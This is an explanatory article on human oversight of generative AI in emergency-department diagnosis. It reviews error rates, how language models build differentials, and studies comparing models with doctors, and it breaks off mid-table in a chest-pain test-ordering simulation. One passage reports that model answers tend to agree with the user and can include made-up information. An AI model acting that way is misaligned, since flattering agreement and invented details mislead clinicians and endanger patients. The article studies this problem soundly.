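# Human oversight of generative AI in emergency department diagnosis and treatment

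## What happens in an emergency department, and where does generative AI come in?

An emergency department (also called A&E, an emergency ward or the ER) is the hospital unit that receives unscheduled, urgent patients. Its staff have to find the people who could die or become disabled within hours, start treating them, and decide where everyone else should go. Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text or other content. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and writes an answer piece by piece from the text a user supplies. It can use a patient's notes to propose diagnoses, suggest tests and treatment, and draft paperwork. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, override and stop that contribution to care. How much oversight is possible depends a good deal on who makes each decision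 in the department and how little information they may have at the time.

### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a 55-year-old woman walks into a British emergency department with chest pain that began two hours ago. Her complaint is common. *Acute coronary syndrome rule-out strategies in the emergency department* (Trainee Emergency Research Network, 2025) followed 8,563 patients with suspected cardiac chest pain at 94 UK sites in spring 2023. These patients made up 5.3% of attendances, and 15.2% of them met the formal definition of a heart attack.

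A nurse usually makes the first decision about a patient at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency. The nurse assigns an urgency level based on the patient's complaint, pulse, blood pressure and a few other measurements. *Guidelines for the Provision of Emergency Medical Services* (2024), from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the specialty's professional body in the UK, calls for triage within 15 minutes of arrival. Triage should normally take less than five minutes of contact.

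She also needs an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary of the American guideline, gives a target of ten minutes from arrival. A doctor has to read the tracing. That doctor often does not know the patient and must interrupt other work to do it, according to *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*. Some tracings show the pattern typical of a blocked coronary artery, and under Milton Keynes University Hospital's *Acute Chest Pain Pathway in ED*, those patients go straight for emergency treatment to open it. Only 1.4% of the UK cohort left with that diagnosis. This patient's tracing looks normal, but a heart attack is still possible.

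She then waits to be seen. In the UK cohort, the median wait was two hours, but the first blood sample reached the laboratory after a median of 87 minutes, so testing had often begun before anyone took a full history.

A junior doctor probably takes the case. RCEM sorts emergency clinicians into five tiers. A more senior clinician must review every patient a tier 1 clinician sees. A tier 4 doctor, who can lead the department with remote support, must be on the floor at all hours. Tier 5 is the consultants, fully trained senior doctors equivalent to attending physicians in the US. The junior doctor asks about the pain, examines the patient and writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. The list includes heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the wall of the aorta, pneumonia, acid reflux and a strained muscle. Some of these are much more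 common than others. In the UK cohort, 15.2% of patients left with a musculoskeletal diagnosis and 19.2% with no abnormality found, while nine of the 8,563 patients had an aortic tear, which can kill within hours.

Blood tests narrow the list of possible diagnoses. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, but the level takes time to rise, so one early result can mislead. The American guidance in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* sets the repeat sample at one to three hours when the laboratory uses a high-sensitivity test, and more than half of the UK sites planned on three. Reassessment means going back to the patient with the new result and checking whether the troponin has risen, whether the ECG has changed and whether she is still in pain. Many hospitals add a risk score. Guidelines at 55 of the 94 UK sites included one, yet the Trainee Emergency Research Network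 found no recorded score for 77.5% of the patients at those sites. A written pathway is a poor guide to what staff do on a shift, and there is no obvious reason why one that includes AI would be different.

The last step is disposition, the decision to discharge, observe, admit or transfer her. About 70% of the cohort went home, and the median stay was five and a half hours. Under RCEM's *Consultant Sign-Off* (2016), a consultant should review anyone aged 30 or over with non-traumatic chest pain, normally in person, before they go home. An experienced trainee can stand in for the consultant. The junior doctor should already have written down a diagnosis or differential and a plan. RCEM's *Consultant Sign-off* (2023), an audit of 126 departments, found that only about half of higher-risk adults had the required senior review in 2022. Consultant-level doctors reviewed 35%, up from 14% in 2016.

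### Why the diagnosis is hard

Nobody in this account knew the patient beforehand. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* lists this unfamiliarity among the causes of error, along with time pressure, high patient volumes and round-the-clock work that tires doctors and patients. Doctors could learn some of what they don't know about a patient from old records, but Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, cite a finding that senior emergency doctors spend only about one minute per patient on those records.

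The doctor is also looking after other patients. A training course for junior doctors, *SPRINT Through Tasks*, gives the example of one doctor on shift with eight patients awaiting disposition, four still to see and two procedures to do. Doctors are interrupted more often when they have more patients at once, according to *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents*.

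The evidence that interruptions cause misdiagnosis is weaker than intuition suggests. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary-care physicians, but its three experiments did not show that interruptions made diagnosis worse. Those results may not carry over to a real night shift. Even if interruptions don't impair reasoning, they take up time in which a doctor might have checked an AI's suggestion.

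### How often it goes wrong

The best available overall estimate is that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calculated this figure as a weighted average from two studies. The first used a Spanish hospital's 2004 records of patients who went home. Assessors found errors in 20% of 250 patients who returned within 72 hours and in 4% of 250 who did not. Because very few patients returned, the overall rate for patients who went home was about 4.1%. The second was a Swiss study of 755 admitted patients, in which the final hospital diagnosis differed meaningfully from the emergency diagnosis in 12% of cases.

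The estimate for deaths is based on much less evidence. In a Canadian study, one of 503 patients died after a delayed diagnosis of a torn aorta, which gives a rate of 0.2% with a confidence interval from 0.005% to 1.1%. Newman-Toker and colleagues judged that interval implausibly wide and used other data, including deaths among older Americans in the week after discharge, to narrow it to between 0.1% and 0.4%. A rate of 0.2% across all US emergency department visits would mean about 250,000 deaths a year.

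Nine emergency medicine organisations objected to the AHRQ report in EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). Part of their objection concerned training, since Spain had no residency in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none. The deeper disagreement is over what counts as an error. In their view, an emergency doctor who rules out the lethal causes and writes "chest pain" has done the job, and a more specific diagnosis three days later does not make the first one wrong. The report adopted the US National Academies' stricter definition, which Mahajan (2024) quotes in *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care*. Under that definition, it is an error to fail to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to fail to communicate it.

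Specialists in diagnostic error also disagreed with each other about the review. In ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), Hardeep Singh complained of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking", while Mark Graber, one of the peer reviewers, thought the review had been honest about how few studies it had. Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) defended the error rates as similar to those in other clinical settings, but conceded that the literature was imperfect. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* quotes the review team's defense of the death rate, which is that it fits the findings of autopsy studies.

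*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 302,837 hospitalisations of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions. In 4.5% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Subtracting the visits that would be expected anyway left 3.2% as possible missed diagnoses, ranging from 2.1% for bleeding within the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. This is a share of hospitalisations, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 5.7%, which is a share of visits. It also leaves out anyone who died without reaching a ward.

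The other study, the Swiss *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026), found a changed diagnosis in 10.1% of 515 admitted patients. It did not count conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified in the emergency department, which partly answers the American objection. Five doctors supplied half of the cases, so the sample may not be typical. Each extra point of difficulty that doctors reported on a five-point scale was associated with 42% higher odds of a discrepancy. This is relevant to oversight because doctors seem to have some sense of when their diagnosis may change.

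Roughly one in ten admitted patients leave the department with a diagnosis that is materially wrong or incomplete. The same is true of a few in a hundred of those who go home, though this estimate is less certain. The figure for deaths is too uncertain to support an argument for or against AI.

### How a language model turns a record into a differential

A language model first splits the record into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. If *x* is the record together with the doctor's question, and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

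*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency tasks in general this way, with *x* as whatever the department knows at that stage and *y* as an urgency level, a diagnosis or a note. The probabilities come from training, which adjusted the model's internal numbers until it predicted text well. "Tearing pain through to the back" makes "aortic dissection" a likely continuation because the two appear together in medical writing. Some systems also fetch guidelines or papers and add them to *x*. The model does not examine patients, so if no one has measured the blood pressure in both arms, that clue to a torn aorta cannot influence the list.

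The model assigns probabilities to words, so fluent wording doesn't show how certain a diagnosis is. "This is most likely musculoskeletal pain" is a common sentence in medical writing, and a model can produce it whether the record supports the diagnosis strongly or hardly at all. The probability of a phrase also differs from the probability of a disease, because the model can divide the latter among synonyms such as "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI". A doctor would want the model to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the diagnoses to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be right. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that language models seem well calibrated after their initial training. This is encouraging, but a hospital would still have to check the probabilities against its own patients, and calibrated probabilities don't make the wording a reliable sign of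 certainty. Taylor and colleagues also warn that answers vary with the wording of the question, tend to agree with the user and can include made-up information.

Researchers were working on computer-aided diagnosis long before generative AI. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in the journal *Science* that doctors could express diagnosis in symbolic logic and probability, and that computers could do part of the work. A program could start from how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom, then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each disease is given a patient's symptoms. A group in Leeds used this method for acute abdominal pain in the early 1970s, and INTERNIST-1, a program from Pittsburgh, later scored hundreds of diseases by how well they matched a patient's findings. Somebody had to enter those findings in the program's own vocabulary, and it could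 name only the diseases in its tables, but a doctor could inspect the weights behind an answer. A language model can take the notes as written and name almost any condition, but it has no comparable table for a doctor to inspect.

### What departments might use it for, and what they do use

For the woman with chest pain, a model could offer a second opinion once the junior doctor has written a differential. Taylor and colleagues reason that clinicians are quite accurate when the right diagnosis is among their first impressions, so a longer list might help in some of the cases where it is not. At triage, a model could suggest an urgency level to the nurse, based only on the complaint and a few measurements. It could also suggest a test or treatment, such as a scan of the aorta or a blood-thinning drug. Such suggestions lead more directly to action, and a bad one can hurt her even when the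 diagnosis is right. Drafting notes carries risk too, because the next doctor may know her mainly through the summary and could miss that her father died of a torn aorta if the draft leaves it out.

Research has concentrated on diagnosis. Of the 46 papers that Srirag and colleagues surveyed, 35 dealt with diagnosis and assessment, six with disposition and five with triage. Only one collected its data alongside live care, and none reported deployment in an emergency department's workflow. Emergency departments have adopted AI for other tasks first. Harden, in *AI in Emergency Medicine*, wrote in August 2026 that various US departments were using it for voice-to-text notes, workflow automation, rapid image analysis and monitoring of vital signs, generally in support of clinicians. Harden doesn't measure how common these uses are, and neither source would record a doctor typing a case into a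 general chatbot on a phone.

### Oversight and accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for its result and bear the consequences. Someone can have this duty without having oversight, as already happens in emergency departments. Suppose the woman's second troponin is raised and the junior doctor refers her to cardiology. Under RCEM's rules, she remains the emergency team's responsibility until the cardiologists see her, and then becomes theirs. If no bed is free, she stays in the emergency department and its nurses continue to care for her.

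An AI system might rate her risk of deterioration as low. A nurse at the bedside who sees that she is grey and sweating can disregard the rating and call for help. The nurse then has oversight of the system, but the cardiologist is accountable for the plan, perhaps from another floor and without having seen the rating. A signature on the notes the next morning would record that accountability, but it would come too late to overrule the rating.

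## How accurate are its diagnoses on real emergency records?

Most tests of medical AI use vignettes, which are patient cases written or tidied up for the test. Real emergency notes are harder to work from because they have gaps, abbreviations and contradictions, and much of what they contain turns out to be irrelevant. The most careful test of a language model on such notes so far is an experiment in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). The paper also covers several sets of vignettes, but the headlines about AI beating emergency doctors came from this experiment, which used the records of 76 real patients.

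### The Boston experiment

The patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. It covers 79 patients, so its percentages differ slightly from the published ones. The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period, and all of them had been admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or medical intensive care.

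For each patient, the researchers copied text straight from the electronic record at three points in the visit. The triage text contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint, first measurements and urgency level, along with the nurse's note and suspected diagnosis. The text from after the emergency doctor's assessment contained a history, an examination, blood results, imaging reports and the doctor's written reasoning. The admission text contained the ward or intensive care team's account, including its assessment and plan.

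The researchers gave this text to o1, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They also gave it to two attending physicians in internal medicine, the specialty that looks after adults on medical wards. Each doctor and model then wrote a differential for every patient at every point.

Two other internal medicine attendings decided what had been wrong with each patient. They separately read the whole record, including later visits, and settled their disagreements in person. The same two then scored the lists of diagnoses without knowing who or what had written them. Doctors and models write differently, so the researchers used software to remove the explanations, spell out abbreviations and leave a ranked list of no more than five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found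 that the software had garbled one. The blinding seems to have worked, since each scorer answered "can't tell" more than four times in five when asked to guess a list's source.

The marks follow the Bond score, a scale from 0 to 5 from a 2012 comparison of diagnosis programs. A list of diagnoses scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, and 0 if nothing on it is close. Position on the list doesn't affect the score. Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as a success. In one of their vignettes, about a rare bacterial skin infection, an early version of o1 scored 5 with the right answer in third place, after anthrax and tularaemia.

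At triage, o1 succeeded for 67.1% of the patients, and the two doctors for 55.3% and 50.0%. That is 51 patients out of 76 for the model, and 42 and 38 for the doctors. By admission all three had improved and the gap had narrowed. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter to *Science*, gives the published admission figures as 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, or 62, 60 and 53 patients. (The letter describes the triage figures as diagnoses "at the top" of the list, but any of the five places counted.)

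With only 76 patients, the scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the model's triage score runs from 56% to 77%, and the doctors' intervals run from 44% to 66% and from 39% to 61%. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because all three worked on the same patients. A better test compares the number of patients only the model got right with the number only the doctor got right. The model's lead of nine patients over the better doctor could come from a split of 13 to 4. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 5% of the time. The lead could also come from a split of 20 to 11, for which the figure is about 15%. The totals alone therefore fit both a fairly convincing lead and an unconvincing one. The model's lead of 13 patients over the other doctor is harder to explain by chance.

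These intervals also don't account for the uncertainty from having only two doctors in the experiment. At admission, the two doctors differed by seven patients, while the model differed from the better doctor by two. A different pair of doctors could have changed the result considerably.

### The choice of comparison doctors

The two doctors compared with the model were internists, not emergency doctors. Panthagani (2026), who is training in emergency medicine, made this the first of several objections in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* Emergency doctors, she pointed out, get far more practice than internists at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. The results fit this explanation. The internists did worse than the model at triage and after the emergency assessment, when emergency doctors would normally be in charge, but one of them nearly matched it at admission,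 when internists normally take over.

The letter to *Science* instead attributes this pattern to the amount of information in the record. On this account, the model's broad recall of possible causes helps a lot when the record holds only a complaint and a few measurements, and less once scans and blood results have narrowed the possibilities. Both explanations could be partly true, and the experiment can't separate them because the amount of information and the doctors' familiarity with the task changed together. Repeating it with emergency consultants would help, because Panthagani's explanation would be much weaker if they also trailed the model at triage.

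Studies outside Boston have the same problem. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, describes a system that handles simulated hospital cases. Referees complained that the paper's first version compared the system with four residents and two subspecialists. None of the six was a board-certified emergency physician. The doctors in *ChatGPT With GPT-4 Outperforms Emergency Department Physicians in Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), an earlier study of 100 admitted patients, were also residents. This is understandable, because trainees and colleagues from one's own department are easier to recruit than emergency consultants. But when a title includes "outperforms physicians", readers may learn little from it about how the system compares with the people who run an emergency department.

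Panthagani also objected to the task, because an emergency doctor's list deliberately favours conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. For the woman with chest pain in the previous section, a doctor limited to five diagnoses might well list heart attack, aortic tear and a clot in the lung before acid reflux. If reflux was left off the list and turned out to be the answer, the doctor would get a low Bond score despite having done the job properly. This is a good objection for emergency patients in general, but it is weaker for this sample because the hospital admitted every patient in it, and admitted patients are less likely to have something trivial. Studying only admitted patients also limits the result, because about 70% of the UK chest pain patients went home and the Boston experiment included no patients like them.

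The letter's main complaint is that this kind of marking rewards long answers, because a list gets credit for including the right diagnosis and no penalty for wrong ones. On 101 published teaching cases, the early version of o1 put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its first ten 81.2% of the time. The limit of five diagnoses in the emergency experiment reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since a doctor who lists three possibilities has fewer chances than a model that always lists five. The letter treats the emergency experiment as the strongest part of the paper and concludes that o1 was "narrowly better" when information was sparse.

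### One hospital, text only, and 25 patients the model missed

In their preprint, the researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and accept that emergency decisions are often about urgency, disposition and immediate treatment instead of diagnostic accuracy. They also warn that performance could vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the place. Peter Brodeur, a lead author, said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that expose a patient to harm.

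The model received only text. For the woman with chest pain, it would have had a description of her ECG but not the tracing, and it would not have seen that she looked grey. The two doctors also worked from text, so the comparison was even in that sense, but they lacked information they would normally get from seeing the patient. Adam Rodman, a senior author, made a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. A doctor in the room can hear a patient hesitate, telephone other people and investigate further. Rodman considers the models poor at those parts of diagnosis but good at combining information that a doctor has already gathered.

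By the second point, the record contained an emergency doctor's reasoning, and by the third it contained the admitting team's assessment, which will often have named the diagnosis. A model that reads "likely pneumonia, start antibiotics" and writes "pneumonia" has added little. The triage score is the most informative of the three because the model had the least of other people's reasoning to draw on, although it still had the nurse's suspected diagnosis.

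Outside researchers mostly praised the method and warned against the publicity. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The doctors and the model had offered second opinions on paper that nobody acted on. According to Panthagani, NPR later corrected its headline and TechCrunch changed its own. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary but thought that results from Boston would reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. He also objected that the cases came from teaching material, but only the vignettes did, not the emergency records. Faisal leads a project to build a European medical model, so he has a stake in arguing that hospitals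 should not rely on American ones.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised what may be the most important objection for oversight, which is that the paper doesn't analyze the patients for whom the model failed. Xing wanted to know whether the errors were concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. A doctor who knew that could be more careful with those patients, but an average of 67% doesn't show when to be careful. The study is too small to answer the question, with only 76 patients and 25 misses at triage. If 20 of the patients had been over 80 and the model had been right about 12 of them, the confidence interval for that 60% would run from 39% to 78%, so the model could be much worse on very old patients or somewhat better. An answer would need at least several hundred patients, preferably from several hospitals.

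Some of the criticism will soon be out of date, because several stronger models have come out since OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. As Faisal noted, each generation has outperformed the last, so a current model would probably do better on the same 76 records, and the 67% probably underestimates what AI can do now. But a higher score would not make the comparison with emergency doctors any more valid, and a better model would still have only the written record to work from.

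Rodman makes the modest claim in Narang's article that the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data and is not just a product of how vignettes are written. The experiment supports this well. Rodman also told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*) that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

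### Three other tests on emergency patients

Three studies from 2026 can be compared with the Boston study. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues) compared five models with junior emergency doctors at a Zhejiang University hospital in Hangzhou, China. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues) tested four models on much sicker patients in Shenzhen. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, a small feasibility study from Tel Aviv University, was the only one of the four to collect data while the patients were still in the department.

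| Study | Patients | Comparison doctors | Reference diagnosis | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (*Science*) | 76, all admitted | Two internal medicine attendings | Two other internists' reading of the full record | Exact or very close diagnosis anywhere among five | At triage: o1 67.1%; doctors 55.3% and 50.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | 154 with medical (non-surgical) conditions, all admitted | 15 junior emergency doctors | Final diagnosis on the front sheet of the record | Main diagnosis, marked from 0 to 2 | Best model 90.0%; doctors 77.5% |
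| Zheng and colleagues | 184 in emergency intensive care | None | Consensus of three senior intensive care doctors | First diagnosis listed | 58.2% to 68.5% on first-day data; 51.6% to 64.1% on the full record |
| *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* | 32 walk-in patients | The treating emergency physicians | Discharge diagnosis | Agreement beyond chance (κ) | 0.54 (0.24 to 0.90) |

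In the Zhejiang study, the junior doctors had finished their residency training and worked for three to five years. The models and the doctors had each patient's history, examination findings, test results and imaging reports, which is much more information than a triage note contains. The records came from real patients, but the researchers had transcribed them into a structured form. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was the most accurate, and GPT-4o and Grok 3 also beat the doctors by a statistically significant margin. Doubao and Gemini 2.0 did not. The paper gives Gemini 2.0's accuracy as 86.0% in one passage and 82.5% in another.

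The 90.0% and 77.5% seem to be average marks as a share of the maximum, with half credit for a partly correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 got 83.1% of diagnoses fully correct and the doctors 61.5%. This gap is wider, but some of it may be due to wording. Wei and colleagues report that the doctors often lost marks for vagueness, such as writing "respiratory tract infection" where the models wrote "acute suppurative tonsillitis". The vaguer diagnosis may not change what the patient is given. Respiratory disease was the only group of conditions in which any model had a statistically significant lead. The American emergency organisations had much the same dispute with the AHRQ review over whether such vagueness counts as an error.

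The markers also rated how complete each differential was, and every model scored higher than the doctors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this measure had no penalty for irrelevant diagnoses. They say a model that suggests lung cancer and lupus for a patient with a cold could score well, though it would be unacceptable in practice. In a trial run, they told the models to give no more than five secondary diagnoses, and the models often gave all five, as if the limit were a target. Irrelevant diagnoses add work for a doctor on a shift, because somebody has to consider and reject each one. The models answered within 6 to 14 seconds, while the doctors took about six minutes per patient, but a doctor who wanted to check a model's answer properly would still have to spend much of those six minutes reading the record.

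The intensive care study didn't compare the models with doctors, so it can't show whether the models did better or worse than the people who treated these patients. Its reference diagnoses were the most careful, however. Three senior specialists worked independently, and a wider panel settled their disagreements. For the first-day test, the specialists used only information available in the first 24 hours, so they had no more hindsight than the models. The models included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and Qiyuan 3.0.1, which the Chinese manufacturer Mindray had adapted for critical care. Every model put the right diagnosis first for fewer than 70% of the patients.

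All four models did slightly worse once they had the full record. None of the declines was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance, but the models showed no sign of the improvement seen in Boston. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a long record may obscure the important findings, which would fit Rodman's remark about month-long stays. With the full record, GPT-5.1 was wrong for 75 patients. For 48 of them, it had the wrong cause or organ system altogether, an error too serious for a busy doctor to safely ignore.

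In the Tel Aviv study, patients told their history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited for test results, and an outside doctor separately entered details from their files. An emergency expert, who did not know which assessment was which, then compared the model's work with that of the treating doctors. The κ in the table corrects for lucky agreement. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two assessments agree and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, then

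κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A value of 0.54 is moderate, but with 32 patients the interval stretches from poor agreement to almost perfect. The measure also has a built-in limit. A discharge diagnosis normally comes from the treating team, so the model could match the doctors but could not show that it was better than them. In about a fifth of cases it picked up something in the history that the emergency doctor had not recorded. It also recommended more tests and more admissions than the doctors did. That could be sensible caution or wasted beds, and a study of this size can't tell which.

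### Why the percentages can't be ranked

These numbers were measured in different ways, so they don't show that DeepSeek-V3, at 90%, is better than o1, at 67%, or that GPT-5.1 is worse than the older GPT-4o. The o1 figure is for triage notes, while the DeepSeek figure is for records with the tests already done. The o1 figure also counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of five, while the GPT-5.1 figure counts only the first diagnosis.

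The intensive care study shows how much the marking rule alone can affect the score. Given the full record, GPT-5.1 was right about 109 of 184 patients (59%). For 78 of those, its diagnosis did not match the reference code exactly, but the researchers accepted it because it meant the same thing. The same answers would have scored 31 (17%) if only exact matches had counted, and 121 (66%) if the researchers had also accepted the right diagnosis in second or third place. Accepting equivalent wording is surely the right choice here, but different teams will judge equivalence differently.

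The mix of patients matters as well. A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy for each condition, weighted by how common the condition is:

*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ,

where *w* is the share of patients with a condition and *a* is the model's accuracy for it. GPT-5.1 was right about all 10 patients with severe pancreatitis and only 14 of 36 with severe pneumonia. If it had the same accuracy in a unit where four patients in five had pneumonia and the rest had pancreatitis, it would score 51%. With the proportions reversed it would score 88%. The numbers behind this example are small, but a hospital that expects a published score to hold for its own patients is making an assumption about its case mix, usually without checking.

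The reference diagnoses also differ, and some are better than others. They include an internist's reading of later visits, the front sheet of a Chinese hospital record and an emergency doctor's opinion at discharge, and none of these is certain to be correct. A difference between the model and the doctors does carry some meaning within one study, where both had the same patients and information and the same people marked their answers. Even this comparison has limits in the Zhejiang study. Each model read every record, but only one doctor read each record, so one weak doctor could affect the results for a whole batch of ten patients.

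### A second opinion for a junior doctor or for a consultant

Differences within studies suggest that a model is more likely to help a junior doctor than a senior one. Most of the evidence comes from Zhejiang, where the best models clearly beat doctors with a few years' experience. There is no comparable result for emergency consultants, because the Boston attendings were similarly senior but worked in another specialty, and the Tel Aviv study could measure only agreement.

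A second opinion is useful when it is right and the doctor is wrong, but the Boston totals give only a wide range for how often that happened. The better doctor missed the diagnosis at triage for 34 patients. The model must have been right about at least 9 of them and could have been right about all 34. If it was right about all 34, it was also wrong about 25 patients whom the doctor had diagnosed correctly. A hospital that wants to know whether a model would add anything needs the patient-by-patient comparison.

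A rough calculation shows why seniority matters. In the Zhejiang data, junior doctors gave fully correct diagnoses in 61.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 83.1%. If their errors were unrelated, then in 100 patients the model would correctly diagnose about 32 whom the junior doctor had got wrong, and get about 10 wrong whom the doctor had got right. For a consultant who correctly diagnoses 90 patients in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same model would correct about 8 errors and contradict about 15 correct diagnoses. In practice the errors are probably related, because a misleading record can mislead both the doctor and the model. This would reduce the corrections and the false contradictions by the same number, so corrections would still outnumber false contradictions for the junior doctor but not for the consultant.

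A consultant could still benefit from the model. Correcting eight errors in every 100 patients would be a large benefit if the consultant could recognise them, and trials in which doctors use the model are needed to test whether they can. Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use of the technology is as an early signal that a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. On the illustrative figures above, a system that alerted the consultant to every disagreement would do so for roughly two dozen patients in every 100, and it would be correct in eight of those cases.

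## Can it choose tests, rank urgency and avoid dangerous misses?

In the Boston and Zhejiang studies, the models read records in which other people had already chosen the tests. In an emergency department, a nurse first has to decide which patients can wait, and a doctor then has to choose the tests. A model that names the right disease from a finished record might still do either job badly.

### A chest-pain test in which the model has to ask

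In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation, EDBench-CP, to find out whether models can choose tests. It replays 9,302 real chest-pain visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the Boston experiment, one step at a time. All the patients were admitted.

The model starts with what staff could have known when the patient arrived, including the patient's age, complaint, urgency level, pain score and account of the symptoms. At each step it writes an interpretation of the evidence so far and requests one item, such as an ECG or a blood test. The simulation returns the result the hospital recorded and adds the item's estimated price to a running total shown to the model. The physical examination and past medical history are free. An ECG costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the chest arteries $281. The model can submit its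 final answer, a main diagnosis and any secondary ones, at any point but must do so by the twentieth step.

One patient, a 55-year-old man, had had chest pain on walking for three weeks and arrived with a heart rate of 124. His ECG was abnormal but didn't point to a clear cause, his troponin was normal and his chest X-ray was clear. A model that ordered only those tests would have spent $93 and could have stopped at a diagnosis of non-cardiac chest pain. But the blood sample with the normal troponin also showed D-dimer, a by-product of clotting, at four times the upper limit of normal. A CT scan then found clots in every lobe of his lungs. The full sequence of tests in the paper's example costs $661.

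Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores each answer from 1 to 5 against the hospital's discharge diagnosis. A 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the tested model gave the right cause of the chest pain as its main diagnosis. A dangerous miss is a 1 or 2 for a patient who turned out to have a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a torn aorta or a collapsed lung. If the patient has a clot and the model lists it second, the answer gets a 3 and does not count as a dangerous miss. That seems fair if a doctor will read the whole list.

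The researchers used one model to mark the others' answers and checked it against a physician who had scored 400 answers without seeing the model's marks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.74. When a dangerous miss was randomly paired with another time-critical case, the marking model gave the miss the lower score about 91% of the time. The researchers had tuned the marking rules to a physician's ratings, so agreement with a different doctor could be lower.

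### How many dangerous conditions the models missed

Ten models worked through 400 of the visits. The researchers deliberately included many dangerous cases, so 139 of the 400 patients (35%) had a time-critical main diagnosis, compared with 16% in the full collection. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was correct for about half of the patients. Dangerous-miss rates ranged from 24.5% to 45.3%, or about 34 to 63 of the 139 time-critical patients. The lowest rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 32%.

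All ten models had open weights, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. That matters to hospitals that don't want patient records to leave the building. However, the models were fairly small, and none of the strongest commercial models were tested. A leading commercial model would probably miss fewer dangerous conditions, but these results can't show how many fewer.

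Four attending emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou did the same task. The researchers discarded submissions that took less than 30 seconds or involved no examination, which left 307 cases. For those cases, the table compares the doctors with the nine models that can also read images.

| | Mean score (1 to 5) | Cost of tests per patient | Dangerous-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | $105 | 24.8% |
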